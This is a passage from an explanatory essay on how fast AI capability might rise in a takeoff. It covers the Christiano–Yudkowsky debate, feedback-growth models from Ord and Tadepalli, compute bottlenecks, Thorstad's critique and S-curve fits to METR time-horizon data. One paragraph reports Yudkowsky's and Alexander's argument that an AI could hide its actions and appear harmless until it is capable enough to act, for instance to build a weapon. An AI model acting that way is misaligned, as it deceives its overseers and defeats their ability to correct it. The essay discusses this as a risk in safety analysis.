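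He also compares chimpanzees with humans. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. So a small change in a mind's design can make many new abilities possible at once.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build machines. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find and exploit any easy improvement long before it can cause a large jump. AI Impacts' data offer some support. Trends in product features that are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. However, the categories are rough, and Grace leaves open whether effort devoted to a measure makes progress on it smoother.

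Christiano also expects AI's contribution to AI research to overtake people's when AI is improving about as fast as human researchers can improve it, with its impact doubling in roughly a year. The next two doublings might take six months and then three. A takeoff lasting days would require AI to contribute little until it was already improving at an enormous rate, and he sees no reason to expect that. He thinks earlier surprises such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, came from fields where nobody had spent much money. He expects competitors to fill such gaps when trillions of dollars are going into AI.

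Yudkowsky argues that the capacity for human-like generality may still arrive all at once, however hard companies look for intermediate versions. The atomic bomb shows that heavy investment doesn't guarantee gradual progress, though the Manhattan Project was itself a sudden increase in spending on explosives research. Alexander accepts that sudden jumps happen but thinks that predicting one that is near but not yet visible requires positive evidence. He also doubts the comparison with a nuclear reactor, because AI research has no obvious equivalent of the neutron losses that make a reaction die out. An AI that keeps finding improvements is already past the threshold, and the speed of the transition then depends on how long each improvement takes.

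The exchange did not settle the matter, and each side accepts that the other could be right. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano also says that a hard takeoff becomes very likely if people cannot or will not use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly start. In that case the jump would come from a change in human policy, even if the technology had improved smoothly.

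Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which quantities have to change smoothly. Language models have improved fairly steadily at predicting the next word of a text, but nobody could tell from that score when a model would acquire a particular skill. Alexander imagines an AI whose score improves by only one point a year, but which is useless one year and able to take over the world the next. Christiano offers to make gradual predictions about quantities that matter more directly, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect those quantities to reveal the danger in time. Both views are compatible with an S-curve in capability.

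### A smooth takeoff can be fast

Christiano's definition of "slow takeoff" includes a decade in which output grows 170-fold, although people who hear the term can easily conclude that they have more time. He titles one section of his essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress" because he thinks weaker AI systems will transform the world before the most powerful ones arrive. Yudkowsky objects that this makes the effects earlier only relative to superintelligence, and that they may come later when measured from today.

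A smooth takeoff may also take fewer years than a sharp one. If AI helps with AI research throughout a smooth takeoff, each improvement speeds up the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff most of that help comes at the end. The terms "smooth" and "sharp" would cause less confusion than "slow" and "fast".

A gradual takeoff gives warning, allows trial and error, and keeps rivals close together, but all three advantages weaken as the curve becomes steeper. A ten-year climb provides warning, but people must still act on it. Yudkowsky points to Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators moved slowly and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

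Another test is whether researchers can learn by trial and error fast enough to keep up with AI progress. On the millionfold S-curve, capability grows about 20-fold in the two years around the midpoint. If researchers spent those two years studying one system, it would be about one-twentieth as capable as the newest AI by the time they finished. Their results might still apply to the newest AI, but they could not assume so.

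A single project could also pull far ahead without any jump in capability. When capability rises by 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, a project one year ahead of its nearest rival has a system 12% more capable. At the steepest part of the millionfold curve, the same lead makes its system about 4.5 times as capable as the rival's. That gap would upset the balance Hanson hopes for, unless extra capability brought little extra power.

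Deception is a danger whether AI progress is fast or slow. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait, and that one certain of hiding everything could act. Its ability to hide its actions might therefore improve smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly. Alexander gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles its IQ every six months and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon. It would only need to appear harmless for a year, which could easily fit within a ten-year curve. During the most important part of that curve, the AI's progress would look slower than it was.

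Raemon, a commenter whom Alexander quotes, thinks a smooth takeoff may be more frightening than a sudden one. Nobody planning a decisive action could count on the strategic situation staying roughly the same until they were ready. Less advanced systems could also cause a catastrophe before any superintelligence existed, and people who prevented that would still have to deal with the superintelligence.

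## What makes the curve steepen and what makes it flatten

When AI systems help with AI research, each improvement can speed up work on the next one. That work may also get harder faster than AI can help with it. Many models of the process start from a single feedback equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets how fast the climb begins. The exponent r describes how much present capability adds to further progress. If r is 0, AI doesn't affect its own progress, and capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gain keeps growing but the percentage growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate of progress, and growth is hyperbolic, reaching infinity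 at a finite date.

Small differences in r matter a lot. Every curve in the table starts at a growth rate of 44% a year, the early rate of a logistic curve with a ten-year transition width. The last column adds a ceiling at a million times the starting level and reduces growth by the same percentages as in a logistic curve.

| Exponent r | Level after ten years with no ceiling | Transition width with a ceiling |
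|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10 times the start | about 6,800 years |
| 0.9 | about 38 times | about 37 years |
| 1 | 81 times | 10 years |
| 1.1 | about 330 times | about 2.7 years |
| 1.5 | infinite after 4.6 years | about 6 days |

The height of the ceiling also affects the width of the curve here, though it doesn't in a plain logistic. If r is 1.1, raising the ceiling by another factor of a million shrinks the width from 2.7 years to about eight months, because capability is growing much faster by the time it nears the ceiling. If r is 0.9, the same change increases the width from 37 years to about 145.

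### Where the exponent comes from

Ord traces many recent versions of the equation to a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In that theory, L researchers improve technology at a rate of δL^λA^(1−β), where A is the level of technology and δ is the productivity of each researcher. Here λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. If the number of researchers never changes, technology can't sustain even exponential growth.

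AI changes this result because better software also increases the number of researchers. Suppose AI can do research as well as people, and A measures how efficiently it uses computing power. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing power multiplied by A. Replacing L with this product gives the feedback equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is singular whenever λ is larger than β.

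For example, let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by about 52%. It also leaves ideas that are harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by about 29%. Overall, the growth rate rises by 7% with every doubling, and r is 1.1.

Ord points out that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since A stands for efficiency, not intelligence. He regards the model as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

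### Why faster than exponential need not mean infinite

The equation makes singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, look easier to achieve than it is. When the rate of progress is a power of capability (A), all growth faster than exponential is singular, but Ord shows that this results from the choice of formula. If the rate is A log A instead, each doubling of capability more than doubles the rate, by a margin that keeps shrinking. Capability then goes from 10 to 100, to 10,000, to 100 million, at equal intervals. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

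This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord admits the range of such cases is narrow, and duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of that range. He would call these cases a footnote if the equation did not also leave out the time improvements take.

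In the feedback equation, every improvement helps immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this delay to the one between a loudspeaker and a microphone 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which are too short for people to notice. Some steps in AI research could last months or years.

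If improvements come in steps, making the steps bigger isn't enough to produce infinite progress in a finite time. Unless the steps get shorter, only a finite number can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. They have to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Steps that take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on don't shorten quickly enough, because their total length eventually exceeds any limit. Halving the length each time, as in Chalmers's doubling example, is fast enough.

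The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same threshold when he studied computers that design faster computers. A quadratic speed-up, in which the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first, is enough, but a linear one, in which the tenth is ten times as fast, is not. With the quadratic speed-up, if the first generation took two years to design, all the later ones would be finished within about 3.3 years of the start.

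Ord proves that singular growth in steps needs only one other condition, that the gains add up without limit. He gives two extreme examples. In one, the nth round takes 1/n of the original time and multiplies capability by 2^A, so capability grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity in a finite time. In the other, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of the original, and adds only 1/n to capability, yet capability does reach infinity in a finite time.

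If the first round of improvement takes a year and the nth takes 1/n of a year, about 12,000 rounds finish within ten years. If each round improved capability by only 1%, capability would grow by a factor of more than 10^53 in that time, if nothing else stopped it.

Generation time is also different from doubling time, which forecasters quote more often. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but its generation time is half as long. If each round brings a much larger gain than the last, doubling time can shrink towards zero while every round still takes six months. Growth is then faster than exponential, but capability can't become infinite in a finite time.

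Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a floor. An AI might improve its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. Designing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. AI could also shorten training itself, a possibility that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have explored, but Ord expects this to reach a limit too.

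If every new system took six months to build, the six-day transition in the table therefore could not be smooth, but capability could still rise ninefold from one release to the next. Ord counts such jumps among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because people would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

### Four phases

If generation time has a floor and each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. In the first, human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly today's speed. In the second, AI takes over more of the research and the rounds become shorter, so growth is faster than exponential. In the third, the rounds can't get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. In the fourth, capability nears its ceiling and growth slows, completing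 the S-curve.

A numerical example shows how these phases could fit into a decade. Suppose capability doubles in 19 months when AI begins to help, each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, and no doubling takes less than two months. The first ten doublings take about seven years and raise capability a thousandfold. Capability then doubles every two months. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, capability reaches 10% of the ceiling after about 8.2 years and 90% after about 9.2.

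Someone who looked only at the start and end of this decade would see one S-curve. The first half of the climb, measured in orders of magnitude, takes seven years and the second half takes just over two, so 99.9% of the rise in plain units comes after year seven. Although the curve never heads towards infinity in its last phases, people would still have very little time between noticing the machine-speed phase and reaching the plateau.

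AI research can also become dangerously fast without any of this acceleration. If progress by people alone would follow a path A(t), and AI makes everything a constant ten times faster, the path becomes A(10t). The shape is the same, but each year brings a decade of human-only progress. An S-curve that would have taken ten years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling would take one year. Ord writes that this would introduce many of the dangers of an explosion, and it would be worrying regardless of whether r is above or below 1.

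### What could stop the climb

Ord extends the damping term of the logistic curve to faster kinds of growth. He writes the rate of progress as f(A) − g(A), where f is the growth that feedback would produce alone and g is the drag. At first g is close to zero, so the curve closely follows the undamped model. The drag then grows faster than f, and the ceiling is the level where the two are equal.

The drag could mean that AI is approaching some kind of perfection, with fewer improvements left to find. The curve would look the same if the system's size or complexity were holding it back, but progress might then stop well short of perfection.

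Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game if it started too far behind, and could not predict every chaotic system. Physical resources may impose a lower ceiling. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow, so an intelligence that needed more than one star's resources would have to wait a long time.

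Today's technology could impose even lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the compute it has. Engineers could get past either limit by switching to a different technology with its own S-curve. Training data could also run short, especially for skills that people can't easily put into words, leaving AI very capable at some tasks and weak at others. Finally, progress might stall before reaching any of these limits because of a shortcoming in the AI system that started the climb.

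Ord argues that an intelligence explosion could stop well below the highest of these ceilings. He is objecting to people who assume that only the highest one counts and then treat the resulting AI as if it were all-knowing or perfectly rational. Two explosions might also stop at different levels.

Some limits would restrict the speed of progress without creating a ceiling. A cap on how much capability can rise each year would turn the curve into a straight line, and a cap on percentage growth would turn it into an exponential. A minimum time between generations would produce a straight line if each generation adds a fixed amount of capability, or an exponential if each adds a fixed proportion.

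### Estimates of the feedback

Using a takeoff model focused on compute growth, Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. That would fit easily within a ten-year S-curve. Much of the later work has examined the narrower question of whether software progress could keep accelerating if the stock of compute stayed fixed, a possibility Davidson called a "software-only singularity".

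Researchers estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This ratio, λ/β in Jones's notation, is called the returns to research. If it is above 1, each doubling of effort improves efficiency by more than enough to supply the next doubling. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concluded that the evidence on software was inconclusive, but that returns high enough for hyperbolic growth were plausible and people should prepare for them. It also cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after AI reaches a high level of general ability.

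*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of the exponent. The central figures are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision in two separate studies, and 1.89 for language models. Most of their ranges include values both above and below 1. The transition width changes so much between exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 that a forecaster can't tell from these estimates whether to expect a climb of decades or of months.

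Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, also thinks the usual model counts researchers wrongly. Under that model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute.

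AI capability and efficiency must both improve quickly for an explosion to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total output. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one research task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour could raise research output at most about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks. Output then can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, so an AI workforce the size of the human one could at most double output.

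Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. He combines this with estimates from training and calculates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading AI companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold.

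Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's test to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to compute. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

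Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and too dependent on the past to support one. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it gave the lower returns in 80% of cases. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

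The model also shares the feature that Ord criticises. It has no generation time and no ceiling, so every explosion in it reaches infinity at a finite date. The 49% therefore measures how often progress would begin to accelerate under these assumptions, not how long the acceleration would last or how high it would go.

### Compute as a brake

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and he acknowledges that this could be one of the biggest obstacles to an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined how well research labour can replace compute.

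If labour is a poor substitute for compute, a fixed supply of compute limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. For example, if labour and compute contribute equally at first and their elasticity of substitution (how easily one can replace the other) is 0.5, unlimited labour would only double research output. A software-only explosion would still be possible if each discovery made later ones easy enough to find, but then a fixed team of human researchers could produce one without AI.

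If labour replaces compute well, with an elasticity above 1, this obstacle disappears and an explosion looks possible. According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. The answer depends mainly on whether many more AI researchers could learn more from each experiment, or would mostly wait for a turn on the same machines.

Compute needn't stay fixed over ten years. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, and the software loop is the classic case. Ord notes that AI could also develop better chip designs and better ways to make chips. These hardware loops take longer to complete, so they are more likely to matter in a decade-long climb than in one that lasts a few months.

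### How far progress runs before it flattens

The height of the ceiling is the least certain part of these models. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 study by Davidson and Thomas Houlden at the research organisation Forethought, estimates how far software could improve before reaching effective limits. In an online discussion of the study, one author said he made the estimate by asking various people how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, and then having others review the answers.

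The author called these estimates especially speculative. He also accepted the criticism that the true uncertainty was far larger than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. This is because, as the table of exponents shows, a higher ceiling raises the plateau and shortens the last part of the climb when growth is faster than exponential. But a low ceiling could end an explosion while it was still small, however high the initial returns were.

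### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has justified the assumption that rapid growth will last long enough to matter. He is criticizing the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controls their future. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs many strong arguments, and that its leading defenders have offered only suggestive ones.

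Thorstad uses world population as an example of how such forecasts fail. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known hyperbolic model published in 1960 fitted past growth well and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The 2019 projections he cites instead show it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100, less than three times the 1975 level.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. Good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more people and money into the work. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because the problems themselves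 become harder, no matter who works on them.

Bottlenecks can also flatten the curve. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's model gives the same tenfold limit if extra work on some research tasks can't compensate at all for scarce work on others. Under his central assumption, the limit rises to about 370-fold, so the strength of the objection depends on how much the extra work can compensate. Physical limits also slow progress, because factories, power supplies and mines take time to build, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom.

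He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling, exponential increases in compute brought only linear improvements.

The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because a steady gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad's argument holds up better for weather and protein folding. He invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days between 2023 and 2025, has since become an obvious candidate, though it measures the length of tasks, not intelligence, and its growth also depended on rapidly growing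 compute and staff.

Thorstad makes a stronger case when he criticises the evidence for sustained growth. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, and pointed to the gap between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this evidence is "local rather than global". It is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and it does not show that the pattern continues after many rounds of improvement.

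Ord's mathematics supports him on this point. Whether growth is singular depends on how returns behave all the way up, so measurements over a limited range can neither establish it nor rule it out. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If growth kept rising this way, it would not be singular, but it would multiply the measure about 310-fold in a year.

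Davidson and a co-author reply to recent philosophical critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also present evidence that the strong growth assumptions are plausible for machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar position. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety.

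This is the best reply because it concedes the part of the hypothesis that Thorstad attacks most successfully. An S-curve can rise a thousandfold before it stops, even with harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits, provided they begin to dominate late enough. Thorstad's arguments establish that the curve will flatten, but to show that a ten-year climb would be modest, he would also need to show that it flattens soon. The examples of drugs and chips can't settle that for AI.

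The reply itself assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the useful research effort. A reader of the draft objected that copies of one AI would share its blind spots, and that a company staffed entirely by one engineer's copies would become a "groupthink factory". Davidson's co-author answered that copies can learn different things and work on different problems, while a company that keeps hiring people soon has to accept weaker candidates. The reader agreed that the work of a few copies would add up but expected diminishing returns after that. Neither had data on large numbers of copies. The co-author also conceded two errors in the draft's figures for the returns to research.

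### Is the loop running now?

A weak form of the loop already exists. Researchers have used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, multiply matrices more efficiently, write code for new AI systems and run series of experiments. Ord calls these minor examples of partial automation. Tadepalli notes that AI companies now report that AI has sped up their internal research, but each publishes different statistics, and nobody has established which of them would reveal an explosion.

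In September 2026, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the company's research priorities.

Anthropic has attempted a broader measurement. According to Tadepalli, the company's researchers divided its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check individual tasks or use the list to test a model like Tadepalli's.

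A jump from 1% to 26% in six months doesn't imply a similar jump in the pace of research. If AI could do exactly 26% of the tasks and supplied unlimited labour for them, research could go at most about 2.2 times as fast under Tadepalli's formula. If extra work on some tasks couldn't make up for too little work on others at all, the limit would be 1.35 times. The comparison is rough, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, and leading a task under supervision is different from doing it alone. Even so, a company could automate a quarter of its research without anyone outside noticing a change in the trend.

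Under the same formula, the limit rises from about six times today's pace at 50% to about 35 times at 75%. The AI labour needed to approach those limits would have to come from greater efficiency or more compute.

Past trends can't yet show whether the loop sustains itself. Tadepalli treats nearly all the research behind his data as human because AI did only a small part of it in those years. Staff and compute were also growing fast, and either could make progress accelerate without feedback from AI. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know how quickly efficiency is improving in the most advanced models, which Tadepalli considers the most valuable missing figure. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

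## Can the data show where on the curve AI is now?

The data can't reliably place AI on an S-curve. The lower part of such a curve is almost the same as an exponential, and measurements of AI progress are too imprecise to show the difference until the bend is well under way. The data can rule out some curves, though, including one whose inflection point was in June 2025.

### How small the bend is at first

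A logistic curve with ceiling L falls below the matching exponential, L exp(k(t − t0)), by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. The shortfall is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at the inflection point. This follows because dividing the logistic formula by the exponential gives 1 − A/L, where A is the curve's current level.

Someone who follows AI releases would see this shortfall as a delay. If capability doubles every four months, a system that is 10% below the exponential looks like one released 18 days late. At the inflection point, the delay is only four months.

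METR's measurements are much less precise than that. Its interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it added to its chart in May 2026, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the earlier exponential trend had predicted 20 hours for this model, a logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling would give 18 hours and one at its inflection point would give 10, both inside the interval. The logistic curve would have to pass about 58% of its ceiling before its prediction fell below 8.5 hours.

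Using many models narrows the uncertainty, but METR gives every model much the same tasks, so a flaw in the tasks can affect all the results together. An analyst also has to estimate the exponential's growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate can hide a small shortfall from the exponential.

### Why fitted S-curves bend too soon

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why more careful curve fitting doesn't solve the problem. Early data reveal a lot about how fast a quantity is growing, but very little about the damping that will eventually stop it. After the inflection point, new data help locate the ceiling but reveal little about the early growth rate.

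In one of their examples, a quantity grows as a perfect exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, when damping begins. Below that point, a curve with a low ceiling is identical to the lower part of a curve with a high one, so even infinitely many error-free measurements there could not distinguish them. Three error-free measurements would determine a plain logistic curve, but nobody has error-free measurements or a reason to think that AI must follow a plain logistic.

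Fits made before the inflection point also tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and his co-authors simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve as each batch of cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so each of these early fits implied a final level about twice the current one.

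*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the same bias. A fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and larger measurement errors make the bias worse. The survey advises forecasters who get several answers to favour the one with the highest ceiling.

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues describe repeated later forecasts that the world peak was near, while production kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to expect a ceiling, because oil is finite. Similarly, a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a total of about 14 million Covid infections worldwide, but the count had passed ten times that number by the following year.

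### A fitted inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They used METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). METR had reported that a logistic curve fitted to its data would not reach its inflection point until far in the future. Ge and her co-authors fitted a logistic curve whose inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

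Only three of the 15 models came out after that date (Grok-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max), so the evidence that growth had begun to slow comes from three data points.

The paper also suggests why progress might look exponential when it isn't. It divides a model's ability into base ability, which comes from the model's size and training data, and reasoning ability, which comes from further training to work through a problem step by step. The time horizon is proportional to B × (1 + cR), where B is base ability, R is reasoning ability and c is a constant. R is zero for models without reasoning. B and R each follow their own logistic curve.

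The fitted inflection point for base ability is 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. For reasoning ability, it is 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. On this account, base models were levelling off in late 2024, and reasoning kept the overall trend going.

A theorem in the paper describes the general pattern for the product of k logistic curves of equal steepness whose inflection points come at regular intervals. Before the first inflection point, the product grows as exp(kx), where x is time. As each component levels off, the growth rate falls by about one unit, from k to k − 1 and so on. With two components, the growth rate halves when the first levels off and drops towards zero when the second does. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

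The simple version of the theorem therefore fits what happened poorly. It implies that doubling times should have lengthened once base models levelled off, but they shortened after 2024. The fitted two-part model avoids this problem because it lets reasoning improve faster than base ability did.

The researchers compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and the measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical miss in minutes.

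| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | about 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | 203.69 | about 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | about 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | about 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponential parts | 2,874.67 | about 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues warn against treating the single logistic's apparent large lead in the table as a clear win. They tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, their two-part models have more adjustable numbers than METR's exponential, and the fitting methods differed. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their work as an alternative to METR's view, not a definitive rebuttal.

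### Minutes or logarithms

METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, while the single logistic minimises errors in minutes. Scoring both curves by their errors in minutes therefore favours the logistic.

GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 has one of about 137 minutes. A curve that is 10% too high for GPT-5 misses by about 14 minutes, for a squared error of 188. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of four seconds is too low by a factor of 60 but misses by less than four minutes, for a squared error of about 15. The squared error for GPT-5 is therefore about twelve times as large as the one for GPT-4 when measured in minutes, but the one for GPT-4 is more than a thousand times as large when measured in logarithms.

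A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models, which is also where a fitted S-curve is most likely to bend too soon. A fit to the logarithms has the opposite weakness, since it counts very weak early models as much as recent ones. It is still the better choice here, because ordinary least-squares fitting assumes that every measurement is about equally uncertain, and the uncertainty in METR's measurements is much closer to a constant percentage than to a constant number of minutes. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 46 hours wide, while GPT-4's whole horizon is a few minutes.

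Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They don't report how well a single logistic curve matches the data when it is fitted to minimise errors in logarithms, so the June 2025 date may depend on the choice of scale.

### What METR measured next

The single logistic implied a ceiling that could be checked against later models. GPT-5, released in August, two months after the fitted inflection point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks used for the fit. Given the total error in the table, the curve can miss any one model by at most about 20 minutes, so its height in August was at most about 2 hours 37 minutes. Because the curve was rising, it was lower than that in June. A logistic's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the ceiling here is at most a little over five hours.

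METR had meanwhile moved to a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the implied ceiling by the same percentage gives about eight hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the Pennsylvania preprint, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the low end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is above the adjusted ceiling.

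In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander puts the paper first in a list of cases where people identified an S-curve too early. He reproduces a chart on which the first model released after the analysis is far above the fitted curve.

The single logistic failed, but the new measurements were also high for a steady exponential. METR's original study found that horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's level to about 5.6 hours by May 2026 on the old tasks, or about 8.6 hours after the same 55% adjustment. The adjusted figure is at the very bottom of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview.

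The two-part model is harder to judge because its projection stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so earlier measurements could not distinguish the two. METR published new results in November, five months after the fitted inflection point for reasoning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in the second half of 2026, at least on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

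Ge and colleagues argue that data alone can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, and that the outcome depends on whether researchers find another advance as large as reasoning. The problems above, including the failed prediction of when the curve would bend, don't refute this argument.

### How long a trend can be expected to last

Alexander also cites solar power forecasts as an example of predicting a plateau too early. Year after year, official forecasters expected the amount of new solar capacity to level out, but it kept growing at about the same rate. As with falling birth rates and peak oil, experts knew that a limit existed but expected it too soon.

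Alexander's collection can't show how often such forecasts fail, because he chose cases in which they failed. Growth has also slowed sooner than people expected, as in Thorstad's example of world population. Alexander's own chart of the airspeed record ends in a plateau that has lasted for decades.

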